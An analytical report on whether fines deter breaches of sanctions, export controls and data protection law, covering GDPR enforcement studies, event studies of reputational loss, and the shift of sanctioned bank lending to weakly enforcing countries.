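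Small firms and individuals still risk penalties. In October 2026 a Californian freight company with about a dozen employees paid $175,015, mainly for shipping a machine from a Chinese supplier it had failed to recognise as sanctioned, according to Mr. Sanctions. An individual whose case OFAC judged egregious paid $3.8 million in February, nearly a third of what the country's second-largest bank paid in the autumn.

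Britain moved closer to the American model in June 2022, when its Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) gained the power to fine firms under strict liability. In August 2026 it fined Citibank's London branch £4.7 million for 970 payments worth £19.7 million, most of them made in the months after Russia invaded Ukraine. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) attributes the breaches to backlogs of alerts and staff errors. The software also missed accounts belonging to the blocked Russian shipping company Sovcomflot because the bank's records put the Russian abbreviation "PAO" before its name. OFSI cut the fine by 40% from £7.9 million, with half of the reduction for disclosure and cooperation and the rest presumably for settling.

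A second British office, OTSI, has enforced trade sanctions since October 2024. In May 2026 it gained new controls on exports that might reach a sanctioned country through a third country, which OTSI (2026) calls an important expansion of its powers against evasion. The EU has relied more on criminal law, and a 2024 directive requires every member state to make serious sanctions breaches a crime.

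## Have data protection fines changed how companies handle data?

Companies began to handle data differently around May 2018, when the GDPR became enforceable, probably in part because they feared its fines. It is much harder to tell whether the fines regulators later imposed changed anything further. Most studies compare companies before and after the law took effect, so they measure the combined effect of everything that came with it, including new duties, wide publicity and the threat of losing up to 4% of turnover. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nearly three decades of research on European data protection law and found the evidence modest and scattered.

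### What changed when the law took effect

Companies cut back on the data they kept. Demirer and colleagues compared European firms with American ones using records from Microsoft's cloud computing service. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023), a literature review, reports their finding that by the GDPR's second year, European firms' data storage had fallen by 26% relative to American firms' and their computing by 15%. Demirer and colleagues estimated that the law had the same effect as a 20% tax on the cost of storing data. These figures don't measure whether firms had a lawful reason to keep the data, but a firm that stores less has less to leak.

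Websites also limited their tracking. A tracker is software, often supplied by an advertising company, that follows what people do across different sites. Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, followed 294 publishers from May 2017 to December 2019. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among publishers the law covers with the change among those it does not. Tracking grew in both groups, but covered publishers ended up with about four fewer trackers each, or 14.79% less than the roughly 27 implied without the law. The reduction was clearest for trackers that collect and share personal data. Advertising trackers, which bring in much of the revenue, changed little.

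Johnson and two co-authors found that the number of outside technology vendors that websites used fell by about 15% just after the deadline, but returned to its old level within a few months. *Does Privacy Regulation Harm Content Providers* (2022) describes a similar rebound in tracking on European news sites.

The rebound and the lasting 14.79% gap can both be real. Suppose a European site used 20 vendors before the law, 17 just after it and 20 again a year later, while a similar site elsewhere went from 20 to 23. The European site has returned to 20 vendors, but it would probably have used 23 without the law.

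During the rebound, regulators repeatedly criticised the online advertising industry but, by Johnson's account, did not fine it until the end of 2020. The industry also had a lot to lose by complying, since some research finds that an advertisement sells for about twice as much when it comes with a cookie identifying the user. Johnson and his co-authors do not attribute the rebound to the lack of enforcement alone, because the industry was growing anyway and its norms were changing. But the pattern is what Becker's model predicts if website owners first feared punishment and then saw that none was coming.

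### Fear of the fine

The years before 2018 offer a rough comparison, because many of the GDPR's requirements already existed but the fines were tiny. In 2014 the French regulator fined Google €150,000, which the EU's justice commissioner, Viviane Reding, called "pocket money" and calculated as 0.0003% of the company's turnover (Voss and Bouthinon-Dumas, *EU General Data Protection Regulation Sanctions in Theory and in Practice*, 2021). Companies could sensibly ignore a law with fines that small. Larger fines were one of the biggest changes in 2018, though not the only one.

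Buckley, Caulfield and Becker (2021), in *It may be a pain in the backside but*, asked 14 senior executives at six British and Irish companies how the GDPR had affected their businesses. All 14 stressed how much they cared about protecting data. The researchers thought this sounded contrived and, after closer questioning, concluded that the real motive was fear of a fine. One finance director said the company had so little cash that any small thing could put it out of business.

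Fear did lead to some practical changes. Several companies stopped collecting details they did not need, and one automatically deletes a potential customer's data after a year without contact. Legal and security departments gained more money and influence. A company lawyer said the size of the fines made a good headline in staff training, which fits Arlen and Kornhauser's view that a rule works best when people have it in mind. The executive of a small technology firm recalled that its resellers once activated customers' service only if they agreed to receive spam. EU law had banned unsolicited marketing emails for almost 20 years, but companies seem to have taken the ban seriously only after the GDPR.

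Buckley and his co-authors found their interviewees through personal contacts, and executives have reasons to describe their companies favorably. Two of the six companies had made no changes to their computer systems.

Their fear was also out of proportion to the risk. Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, counted 493 GDPR penalties in 2022 among about 36.7 million organisations in the EU, or one for every 74,000. The average published fine by then was about €1.6 million, so the average organisation had an expected fine of roughly €21 a year. Most fines were for €10,000 or less. Early and Preble argued that a few memorable sanctions fines make managers overestimate their own risk, and GDPR fines may have had the same effect.

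Park and Hastings also used their counts to estimate that 87% of organisations complied with the GDPR, on the grounds that so few had received a penalty. This reasoning is circular, because their formula would give a compliance rate of 100% under a regulator that never fined anybody.

In its discussion paper *GDPR* (2025), the French data protection regulator, CNIL, argues that two common complaints about the law, weak enforcement and crushing compliance costs, cannot both be true of the same country at the same time. They could be true of different companies, though. A cautious manufacturer may spend heavily on advice while an advertising firm with more to gain from breaking the rules risks a fine.

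### Stricter regulators, larger effects

If enforcement matters, the GDPR should have more effect in countries with stricter regulators, and several studies found that it did. They measured strictness with a 2008 European Commission survey that asked companies whether their own country's regulator was stricter than others in the EU. Germany and Sweden ranked as the strictest, and Bulgaria and Greece as the most lenient. According to Johnson, the GDPR had larger effects in the stricter countries on outcomes such as websites' use of vendors and investment in technology start-ups, even after the researchers allowed for differences in income.

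The survey was ten years old by then and was conducted when fines were trivial, so companies that called their regulator strict were probably thinking of its inspections, advice and orders. People in countries with strict regulators may also care more about privacy.

Germany allows a cleaner comparison because each state's regulator enforces the same rules with its own budget. *Effective Regulation and Firm Compliance* (2025) uses these differences to study whether companies' privacy policies became easier to read, as the GDPR requires. An earlier version of the research, by Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato, reported that policies became longer but on average no more readable. Policies were more readable in states where the regulator had more money. The budget made no difference to how much companies disclosed. Disclosure is easy to check, and companies did it in every state. Extra money for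 regulators therefore seems to help most with rules that take judgement to enforce.

Britain's regulator used fines sparingly, but industries that it investigated more often increased their demand for cybersecurity staff by 52%, according to a study in Johnson's review. Those industries may have had the most data to protect, so the investigations may not explain the whole increase.

*Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) compared tracking across ten countries by loading the same websites from each and counting connections to trackers. On 525 globally popular sites, users in Germany and Spain encountered 50.5% fewer tracker connections on average than users elsewhere. The average was 4.2 per site in Germany and 5.3 in Spain, against 11.2 in Australia and 11.7 in California. Brazil, India, Singapore, South Africa and South Korea also require consent before tracking, yet tracking levels there were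 much closer to those in countries that require no consent, according to Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it*.

The article's headline goes beyond its data. Germany and Spain were the only EU countries in the study and the only countries the researchers classed as having high enforcement, so the study cannot separate the effect of European law from that of active regulators. Including Bulgaria or Greece would have helped separate the two.

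### Why foreign firms sometimes comply more

Johnson and his co-authors scanned websites as a French visitor would see them. Foreign sites with few European users cut back more on vendors than sites that mainly served Europeans. The researchers suggest this is because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue.

Two companies that each have a worldwide turnover of €1 billion face the same maximum fine of €40 million. If one earns all its revenue in the EU and the other earns only €50 million there, the fine is 4% of the first company's European revenue and 80% of the second's. The second company gains little from tracking its few European visitors, so complying carefully or leaving Europe is an easy choice.

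This is only an inference from the pattern, because the researchers did not ask companies for their reasons. Johnson notes that regulators may also go easier on domestic firms, in which case European sites would have less to fear whatever the size of the potential fine. Either way, a maximum fine based on worldwide revenue gives a country with a small market far more influence over a foreign company than a maximum based on local sales.

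### One lead regulator

Under the one-stop-shop rule, a company that operates in several EU countries deals mainly with a lead regulator, the one in the country where it has its main European base. When someone in France complained about Amazon's advertising, for example, the Luxembourg regulator investigated because Amazon's European headquarters is there, the business outlet Paperjam reported. The lead regulator must show a draft decision to the other regulators concerned. If they object and the regulators cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national regulators sit, decides the dispute.

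The rule spares companies from parallel investigations in every member state, but it also lets them choose a regulator by choosing where to put their European headquarters. Most of the large American technology companies have theirs in Ireland. In 2021 Voss and Bouthinon-Dumas complained that the Irish regulator had not yet acted against them, which risked leaving the GDPR without a deterrent where it mattered most.

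Ireland has since imposed more in fines than any other EU country. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) puts its total at €4.04 billion by January 2026, out of €7.1 billion for all the countries surveyed. Ireland also imposed eight of the ten largest fines. Other regulators pushed some of these fines up, so the total does not show that the Irish regulator became tougher of its own accord. In December 2020 the Irish regulator proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, but the fine rose to €225 million in 2021 after the Board stepped in. The Irish regulator had proposed no fine in the case that led to the largest GDPR fine, €1.2 billion against Facebook's owner Meta in 2023.

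Some regulators bypassed the one-stop-shop rule. In January 2022, the French regulator announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook under a separate law on cookies, which the rule does not cover. Users of both sites could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. The regulator gave the companies three months to fix this and threatened each with a further €100,000 for every day of delay. Google introduced a "Reject all" button in France that April and then offered it across Europe.

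Google's response to the order is one of the clearest cases of a penalty changing what a company did. The threat of daily payments may have mattered as much as the fine for past conduct, because it gave Google a reason to change. Refusing would have cost €100,000 a day, or about €36.5 million a year, with more fines likely. Google could hardly have ignored the order unnoticed, since anyone could check whether the button was there.

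The French regulator gave websites until April 2021 to follow its new cookie guidance. Johnson and his co-authors found that websites in general cut their use of vendors when the deadline arrived, as they had in 2018.

### Fines imposed and fines paid

By August 2025, Ireland had collected about €20 million, or about half a percent, of the more than €4 billion in data protection fines it had imposed, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, cited in *Are data protection fines effective?* (Linkomies, 2025). Under Irish law, the regulator cannot collect a fine until a court confirms it, and companies that receive large fines usually appeal.

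Companies may still have to pay uncollected fines, so the collection rate understates the deterrent. But delay reduces the real cost of a fine. If Meta pays its €1.2 billion after five years and discounts future money at 10% a year, the fine costs it the equivalent of about €745 million in 2023. Even the full amount was just under 1% of Meta's revenue that year, against a legal maximum of 4%.

The fine also did little to stop the conduct it punished. Meta had been sending Europeans' data to the United States, where the law did too little to protect it from government surveillance. The Irish regulator ordered Meta to suspend the transfers within about five months, but in July 2023, before the deadline, the EU approved a new arrangement for sending data to America, and Meta never had to stop.

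Ireland's regulator has sometimes influenced companies without issuing a fine. In 2024 Meta told the regulator that it planned to train its AI models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. Meta paused at the regulator's request and later revised its plans, and a German court has since allowed the training without users' explicit consent. A regulator that can fine companies billions can make requests they take seriously, so fines may also work through requests like this one, which the collection figures do not capture.

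### The Amazon fine

In 2021 Luxembourg's data protection regulator fined Amazon €746 million for using people's data in targeted advertising without a valid legal basis. It was the largest GDPR fine for almost two years. Luxembourg's Administrative Court annulled it on 12 March 2026 because the regulator had not examined whether Amazon was at least negligent. The EU's Court of Justice had made negligence or intent a condition for fines in the *Deutsche Wohnen* case, more than two years after the regulator's decision. According to CNPD (2026), a statement by the regulator, the Administrative Court upheld nearly all of the regulator's findings about what Amazon had done wrong. The regulator must now reconsider the case and could impose another fine.

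The court also noted that Amazon had already obeyed the order to change its practices before the hearing. The regulator presents this as a success, but the order evidently had this effect whether or not the fine was upheld. The prospect of paying a large fine may have encouraged Amazon to obey, but it is impossible to tell how much from one case.

Without the Amazon fine, DLA Piper's total for all countries falls from €7.1 billion to about €6.4 billion, and Luxembourg's total since 2018 from €746.6 million to about €500,000. Luxembourg's six fines in 2025 ranged from €1,277 to €175,000, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Luxemburg* (2026). A single decision can therefore put a country third in Europe for total fines, so these totals are a poor guide to how often a regulator acts.

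### Deadlines for cross-border cases

In late 2025 the EU adopted a regulation to speed up cases that involve several countries, which will apply from April 2027. Regulators will normally have 15 months to finish an investigation, 12 for straightforward cases and up to 27 for the most complicated ones. The regulation also sets the same test for admitting complaints in all member states and requires the lead regulator to share its view of the main issues early, so that disagreements surface before it writes a decision.

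The Amazon investigation began in 2019 and produced a decision in the summer of 2021, so it might have roughly met the longer deadline. The courts then took almost five years. The new deadlines apply only to regulators, so they will not speed up appeals, which account for much of the gap between fines imposed and fines paid.

### Criminal law or a share of turnover

South Korea's data protection law used to rely heavily on criminal punishment, which could fall on employees when a company failed to protect data. A reform that took effect in September 2023 moved towards administrative penalties. It dropped some of the criminal offences and changed the maximum fine from 3% of the revenue connected with the violation to 3% of total revenue, less any part the company can show was unrelated to it. Around the same time, Korea moved in the opposite direction on workplace deaths, threatening executives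 with prison.

In August 2025 the Korean regulator fined SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator, about 134.8 billion won (roughly $97 million) after a leak of data on some 23 million subscribers. It was the regulator's largest fine up to then. That November the online retailer Coupang disclosed a leak affecting about 33.7 million accounts. In early 2026 the National Assembly raised the maximum fine to 10% of revenue for the worst cases, including serious repeat violations.

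These leaks do not show that the 2023 reform failed, because investigators traced the SK Telecom intrusion to 2021. Lawmakers had little evidence when they raised the maximum fine, since nobody had had time to measure the effect of the 3% limit.

Japan has relied on criminal law, but a company generally commits a crime only if it defies an order from the data protection regulator. There are exceptions, such as selling a customer database for gain. A first violation therefore usually brings no fine if the company obeys when the regulator tells it to stop. The maximum corporate fine is ¥100 million, well under $1 million. In January 2026 the regulator set out a plan to add administrative fines for serious violations that affect many people, with each fine based on what the company gained.

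By Becker's inequality, a fine equal to the gain from breaking the law would remove the expected profit only if the regulator caught every violation. Such a fine would still improve on the present law for companies that worry more about publicity than money.

US prosecutors have used criminal law against an individual executive. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers. The company's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay them $100,000 and had them sign nondisclosure agreements. At the time, the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, was investigating Uber over an earlier breach. Uber disclosed the theft a year later, under a new chief executive. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the agency's investigation and concealing a crime. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge imposed three years' probation and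 a $50,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

Sullivan's crime was hiding the breach, not failing to prevent it. It is sensible to use criminal law against concealment, which is deliberate and makes other violations less likely to be punished, whereas prosecutors could rarely prove that weak security was a wilful choice. Uber avoided prosecution by admitting the cover-up and cooperating, and its new chief executive testified against Sullivan. The case supports Arlen's point that prosecutors often need a company's help to convict its employees.

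Uber settled with American states for $148 million in 2018 over its 2016 data breach. British and Dutch regulators fined it only £385,000 and €600,000 for the same breach, under laws that predated the GDPR. The conviction of Uber's former security chief probably worried others in his job more than any of these sums, but there is little evidence on whether it led them to report breaches sooner or to ask their employers for legal protection.

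### Fining public bodies

*The Effectiveness of Regulatory Penalties in the Public Sector* (2022), a note by economists at the ICO, the British data protection regulator, argues that a fine on a hospital or police force comes out of public money and usually goes back to the state, so taxpayers or patients bear the cost while the people who made the mistake keep their salaries. The note has little direct evidence for this. Its main source is a study of water companies in Czechoslovakia during the transition to a market economy, which argued that fines for environmental damage did not change how publicly owned companies behaved.

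Other countries had already reached a similar view. Of the 30 countries that apply the EU's rules, 11 did not allow data protection fines on public bodies and another 11 set special limits, according to the same note. Ireland, for instance, caps such fines at €1 million.

In June 2022 the British regulator began a trial in which it mostly issued published reprimands to public bodies and reduced the fines it did impose. In 2024 it fined the Police Service of Northern Ireland £750,000 for accidentally publishing the names of its entire workforce, some of whom had reason to fear attack by paramilitaries. It would have fined a private company £5.6 million for the same breach. The regulator reviewed the trial after two years and kept the policy.

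A reprimand costs an organisation nothing directly, so it works only if managers or the politicians above them mind the embarrassment. It may also do little to deter others. The regulator's economists cite research showing that firms revised their expectations after seeing how environmental regulators treated others, and that weak enforcement made compliance worse. For this reason, the economists recommended that any replacement for fines be public.

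## Does the loss of reputation punish more than the fine?

A listed firm that cheats its customers or investors usually loses several times as much from the damage to its reputation as from the fine, but its share price barely changes when it harms outsiders. Most breaches of export controls and sanctions harm outsiders, so the loss of reputation probably adds less to the penalty than executives tend to assume.

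### Measuring the loss

Researchers estimate reputational loss with an event study, which compares how a share moved when the bad news broke with how it would probably have moved anyway. They start with the share's daily returns over some months before the news, usually 100 to 260 trading days, and work out how closely it followed the market. This gives two numbers for each firm: α, its average return on a day when the market does not move, and β, how strongly it responds when the market does. If R is the share's actual return on a given day and M is the market's, then

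abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

The researchers add up the abnormal returns over a few days around the announcement, because news can leak early or take time to affect the share price. They convert the total into money and subtract the fine, any compensation and the expected legal costs. They treat the remainder as the reputational loss.

Suppose a bank worth £10 billion has an α of zero and a β of 1.2. On the day a regulator announces its misconduct, the market falls 0.5%, so the bank's shares should fall 0.6%, but they fall 3.22%. The abnormal return is −2.62%, or a loss of £262 million. If the bank has to pay £31 million in fines and compensation, the remaining £231 million is its reputational loss.

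A single case proves little, since a share price can easily move 2% in a day for unrelated reasons. Researchers therefore average the price changes of many firms and test whether the result could be due to chance. They also need to know exactly when investors learned the news, and to leave out firms that announced something else important that day.

### Cheating customers and harming outsiders

*The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud* (Karpoff and Lott, 1993) is the best-known early study. According to a University of Washington summary, the companies it studied lost an average of $60.8 million in share value. Fines, restitution and other legal costs accounted for 5.5% of that, or about $3.3 million. The rest reflected investors' expectations of lower sales and higher costs.

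Firms caught publishing false accounts also lose more from damage to their reputation than from legal penalties. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, attributed 66.6% of the loss in market value to reputation and 8.8% to legal penalties. Most of the rest was the share price correcting after the false accounts had inflated it.

American cases are hard to study because the news often comes out over several years, first as a rumour, then as an investigation, a settlement and private lawsuits. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided this by using British cases from 2001 to 2011. In those years the financial regulator normally said nothing until it had finished a case, and then announced the misconduct and the fine together. Private lawsuits rarely followed.

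They started with 341 enforcement cases, of which 83 involved listed companies or their subsidiaries. They dropped any of the 83 where the news had leaked, the compensation was unknown or something else had affected the share price, which left 40. In 26 of these the firm had wronged its customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable mortgage products. In the other 14 it had harmed people it did not deal with, for example through weak checks on money laundering. The table gives averages as a share of the firm's market value.

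| | Customers or investors harmed | Outsiders harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% (not significant) |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | none |
| Change left after fine and compensation | −2.31% | +0.43% (not significant) |

The fines for harming outsiders were slightly larger, yet investors reacted only when the victims were customers or investors. The usual explanation is that customers will leave or demand better terms if they learn that a bank has cheated people like them, but have little reason to do so if it has filed poor reports on its trades.

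Across the 40 cases that Armour and colleagues studied, reputational losses were about five times what the firms paid in fines and compensation combined. In the cases with wronged customers or investors, the losses were about seven and a half times that total. The often-quoted figure of nine times covers all 40 cases but leaves out compensation.

The size of the payment did not predict the size of the reputational loss, so a regulator probably cannot increase the loss just by raising the fine. Armour and colleagues also checked whether share prices fell only because investors expected the firm to lose the profits from its misconduct. Misconduct that had clearly raised profits, such as mis-selling, led to no larger losses than misconduct that had not, such as failing to protect customers' data.

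The sample is small, and the result weakens when it includes most of the cases that were originally excluded. With 80 cases, the fall for firms that had wronged customers or investors was 1.32%, and it was still significant in only one of the two statistical tests. The figure for harm to outsiders stayed close to zero throughout.

Pollution cases fit the pattern. Karpoff, Lott and Paul Wehrly found in 2005 that companies that broke environmental law lost market value, but only about as much as the legal penalties cost them.

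It is less clear whether a criminal conviction damages a reputation more than a settlement does. Critics of deferred prosecution agreements say that these agreements lack the stigma of a conviction. Alexander and Arlen reply that the critics assume this without examining it, since an agreement could be written to damage a company's reputation just as much. If investors respond mainly to the facts of the misconduct, the legal label may matter little, and a published statement of facts may matter more.

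### Sanctions

OFAC also announces a case only when it is over, together with the penalty. Berkowitz and colleagues used this timing to study 77 announcements about listed financial firms between 2003 and 2023. The average fine was 0.07% of the firm's market value, but three cases, against Lloyds, ING and HSBC, account for nearly all of that. Without them the average was 0.002%, or $2 million for a bank worth $100 billion.

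They found no reputational loss across the other 74 announcements. This fits the British results, since a bank that handles a forbidden payment has not cheated its customers. They then divided the announcements by how often Americans had searched for "OFAC" on Google in the month before. In the 39 cases with high public attention, a larger fine came with a loss beyond the fine itself.

| Trading days either side of the announcement | Reputational loss as a multiple of the fine | Statistically significant? |
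|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | No |
| 2 | 1.9 | Yes, at 5% |
| 5 | 3.0 | Only at 10% |
| 9 | 6.2 | Yes, at 5% |

These multiples deserve little confidence. Only 22 of the 39 fines were at or above the median, and a loss of 6.2 times a $2 million fine is about 0.01% of the value of a $100 billion bank, which is normally too small to distinguish from everyday price movements. The paper also puts the typical spread of three-day abnormal returns at 0.021%, when 2.1% would be normal for bank shares. If that is a unit error, the multiples are about a hundred times too low, and the corrected ones would run into the hundreds, which is hard to believe for fines this small. The contrast between periods of high and low attention is more interesting, but it also rests on only a few dozen cases.

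Berkowitz and colleagues suggest that OFAC should time its announcements for when the public is interested. At present few people hear of these announcements. The leading financial newspapers and news services reported only 18% of the 74 on the day or the day after.

OFAC fines prominent companies more heavily, according to a study of 207 firms that it penalised between 2010 and 2021. The political scientists who described its "whale-hunting" scored each firm on whether it was publicly traded, ranked among the world's 500 largest companies and had a prominent brand. For violations in the United States, the highest-scoring firms paid on average 5.2 times as much as the lowest-scoring. For violations abroad, the ratio was more than 18, although the estimate for the most prominent foreign firms was very uncertain.

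Their explanation is that a fine on a famous company gets more attention. In 2017 OFAC fined Exxon $2 million over eight contracts, and the researchers counted 730 news items about it in the month before and the month after. A $12 million fine on a Singaporean company the same month got a small fraction of that coverage.

At least part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. The model omitted the value of the illegal transactions, which helps set the maximum fine and is probably higher at big companies. The effect on other firms remains untested, as it does for whale-hunting in general.

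### Export controls

Wiggenhorn, Gleason and Sukhwani (2014), in *An Exploratory Examination of Export Control Act Violations*, studied 75 violations by listed American companies between 1995 and 2010. The average abnormal return was −1.15% over the three days around the news. The returns of −0.41% on the day itself and −0.65% over two days were not significant.

They did not subtract the fines, so even the 1.15% fall does not measure the loss of reputation alone. They report that the average company was worth about $28 million, so a fine of $324,000 would account for the entire fall.

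The fall in share price also varied widely by destination. Shares fell 2.71% when the goods went to a country ranked as more corrupt than the median in Transparency International's index, and hardly moved otherwise. Investors may have suspected bribery as well, or feared a longer investigation, and neither would have much to do with what customers thought of the firm. The effect also appeared only after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Americans presumably took such violations more seriously. This is at least consistent with the finding that sanctions penalties hurt firms more when the public is paying attention.

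The published averages are inconsistent, however. Those for the two groups of destinations imply an overall fall of about 1.6%, while those for the periods before and after September 2001 imply a fall of about 0.7%. It is safer to conclude that share prices fell somewhat than to rely on any of these figures. Wiggenhorn and colleagues found no lasting loss over the next two years for the sample as a whole.

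Supermicro's 33% fall in share price in a day is far outside this range. Besides damage to the company's reputation, its investors had to fear a prosecution of the company itself, a denial order or the loss of its supply of Nvidia chips. An event study would have to estimate how much these risks contributed to the fall before attributing the rest to reputation.

### Data protection fines

A data leak often harms a company's own customers, so reputation should matter more here. *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms*, by Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues, examines 25 GDPR fines announced in 2019. They started with 277 fines, 71 of them involving listed groups, and stopped at the end of 2019 to keep the pandemic out of the data.

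Share prices fell by an average of 0.96% over the four trading days starting with the announcement. The fall was no longer significant after six days, and after eleven the average change was slightly positive. Ford and colleagues tried ten periods and based their further analysis on the one with the largest fall, which makes the result look stronger than it is.

They conclude that the loss in market value far outweighs the fine in almost every case, but their own figures suggest that much of this loss is noise. BNP Paribas was fined €2,000 and supposedly lost €935 million in value as a result. Alphabet, Google's parent, was fined €50 million and supposedly lost €19 billion, but they calculated this using its market value in February 2021, two years after the fine. Deutsche Wohnen's shares rose 3.2% after a fine of €14.5 million.

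Investors have also usually heard the bad news before the fine. When a fine follows a data leak, they have known about the leak for months, and earlier studies that Ford and colleagues cite found that share prices fell about 1% to 3% when companies first disclosed a leak. Other GDPR fines punish tracking or a missing legal basis for processing data, and the people harmed may not be the company's customers. Google's users, for example, do not pay it, and the advertisers who do may benefit from the tracking.

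### From share prices to conduct

None of these studies measured whether firms broke fewer rules afterwards. A fall in a company's share price reflects what investors expect it to lose, and a company can lose money without changing how it behaves.

In principle, reputation could deter a great deal. If L is the reputational loss, a firm that cares only about its average profit complies when

p × (F + L) > G

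In the earlier example of an exporter with a 40% margin, a fine of twice the transaction's value deterred a violation when the chance of punishment was above 20%. If the exporter also expected a reputational loss of seven and a half times the fine, that threshold would drop to about 2.4%. If it expected no such loss, as the British figures suggest for harm to outsiders, the threshold would stay at 20%.

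Employees bear little of this loss, however. A manager with $1 million of company shares loses about $26,000 when the share price falls 2.62%, which is less than the $50,000 commission in the earlier example. Managers may worry more about their own reputations, but share prices do not measure that.

Reputational loss can give firms a reason to hide violations. Suppose a firm discovers a violation that will cost it $1 million in fines and $7.5 million in reputation. If reporting it halves the fine but the story still becomes public, the total cost falls from $8.5 million to $8 million. Reporting therefore saves money only if the chance of discovery would otherwise be above 94%, unless investors treat firms that come forward more leniently. Uber's payment to its hackers shows that firms can be tempted to stay silent. The problem is worst for the violations that customers care about most, which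 strengthens the case for punishing concealment separately.

### Outsiders, private firms and states

The buyer of an illegal export gets what it wanted. The people at risk, such as those within range of a missile that contains the part, are not the seller's customers, so they cannot take their business elsewhere. Many other rules that protect the public also protect people who never deal with the firm that breaks them. When a government sets penalties for breaking such rules, it should assume that the market will add little to them.

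Publicity may still help where it gives those who do business with the firm a reason to leave. A denial order gives suppliers that reason directly. Banks and insurers may also drop a firm after a sanctions case, more from fear of their own regulators than from disapproval.

Only about a quarter of the British financial cases and a quarter of the GDPR fines involved listed groups. A private company can also lose long-standing customers, though the loss will not show up in a share price, while a smuggler's shell company has no reputation to protect.

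State-owned firms are probably the least exposed to reputational loss. Their lenders may be state banks, their customers may have no other supplier, and the state can cover their losses. If the state wanted the forbidden trade, criticism from a foreign regulator may not harm the managers at home.

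## What happens when one country enforces a shared rule weakly?

When one country enforces a shared rule weakly, some of the forbidden business tends to move there, even if the country has formally adopted the rule. This has happened with bank lending and probably with AI chips. Where researchers have measured the shift, only part of the business moved, so a weak enforcer usually makes a shared rule less effective but not useless.

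### The weakest link

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described the extreme case in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). He imagined a low-lying island whose landowners each build the sea wall along their own stretch of shore. The sea comes in over the lowest section of wall, so that section's height determines how well everyone is protected, and extra height elsewhere is wasted.

Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about such cases, because the owner of the lowest stretch of a dike also gets flooded and so has a reason to build it up. Countries have less reason to strengthen weak law enforcement. A country that lets forbidden trade through its ports may earn fees and investment from it, while the resulting missiles threaten somebody else.

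One country's weak enforcement can undo a shared rule only if the regulated activity can move there and still cause harm elsewhere. Workplace safety mostly doesn't meet these conditions. If one country stops inspecting building sites, more of its own workers may die, but sites in other countries stay as safe as before. Data protection in the EU meets both conditions, because a company can serve all of Europe from Ireland. AI chips meet them easily, since a few fit in a suitcase and their owner can copy a trained model anywhere.

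Moving also costs money, which adds a term M to Becker's inequality. If p is now the chance of punishment in the weakest-enforcing jurisdiction, the country where the expected penalty is lowest, the firm gains by moving and breaking the rule there if

G > p × F + M

Suppose an exporter would make $400,000 on an illegal sale and faces a $2 million fine. At home the chance of punishment is 25%, so the expected penalty is $500,000 and the exporter does not sell. In a second country the chance is 5% and the expected penalty is $100,000, so the exporter sells from there if moving costs less than $300,000. Doubling the chance of punishment at home would change nothing, because the exporter already does not sell from there. Raising the chance to 15% in the second country would stop the sale unless moving cost less than $100,000.

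### German banks and their foreign affiliates

The best evidence of leakage comes from German banks, which must report the lending of their foreign branches and subsidiaries separately to the central bank. *Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses* (Efing, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2018) uses these reports to study eleven EU sanctions episodes between 2002 and 2015. The data include about 2.4 million observations, each giving one lender's total assets in one country in one month.

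Lending to a country might fall after sanctions because a war or recession there reduces demand for loans. To allow for this, one study compared German lenders in different places that dealt with the same sanctioned country in the same month. Weaker demand should affect all of them, so it cannot easily explain why a bank in Frankfurt cut its lending while its affiliate elsewhere did not.

They also divided the lenders by whether their host country belonged to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. The table shows how the average lender's assets in a sanctioned country changed.

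| Where the German lender was based | Change after sanctions |
|---|---|
| Germany | −38% |
| All other countries | No significant change |
| FATF members, including Germany | −27% |
| Countries outside the FATF | +66% |
| Nine countries that the FATF had called non-cooperative | +126% |

FATF membership is a rough measure of how strictly a country enforces sanctions. Some small non-members, such as Liechtenstein, may enforce them well, in which case the true contrast is larger than the table shows. The last row is based on only nine host countries.

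Efing, Goldbach and colleagues (2023), in the published version of the paper, looked at whether the countries hosting German banks' affiliates had adopted the same sanctions as Germany. Some had not, so the affiliates' extra lending there may have broken no local law. But affiliates also lent more in countries that had adopted the sanctions, if those countries had weak institutions and weak policies against crime. Formal adoption was therefore not enough where the authorities were less able to enforce the rules.

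The 2018 version reached a different result on a related point. It found no identifiable difference between locations when the whole United Nations had imposed the sanctions, but a clear difference when only the EU had. The published result deserves more weight, but the disagreement suggests that the result depends on how researchers classify the sanctions and the host countries.

*Financial sanctions*, the researchers' article in The Conversation, summarises the published figures. Affiliates outside the FATF increased their positions in sanctioned countries by 95% relative to German banks inside it, and by 151% in blacklisted countries. Because these figures are relative, they include the cuts made by the banks inside the FATF. On the same basis, the 66% rise and 27% fall in the earlier version amount to a gap of about 127%, so the published estimate of 95% is smaller but still large.

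At the end of 2015, affiliates outside the FATF held only 2.6% of what all the foreign affiliates of German banks held in sanctioned countries. In the 2018 version, the average position of all German lenders, wherever they were, still fell by about 24%, although this estimate was only weakly significant. The sanctions lost only some of their force, probably because moving a loan to another country takes staff, licences and a willing affiliate. On Hirshleifer's island, where the lowest sea wall determines everyone's protection, they would have lost all of it.

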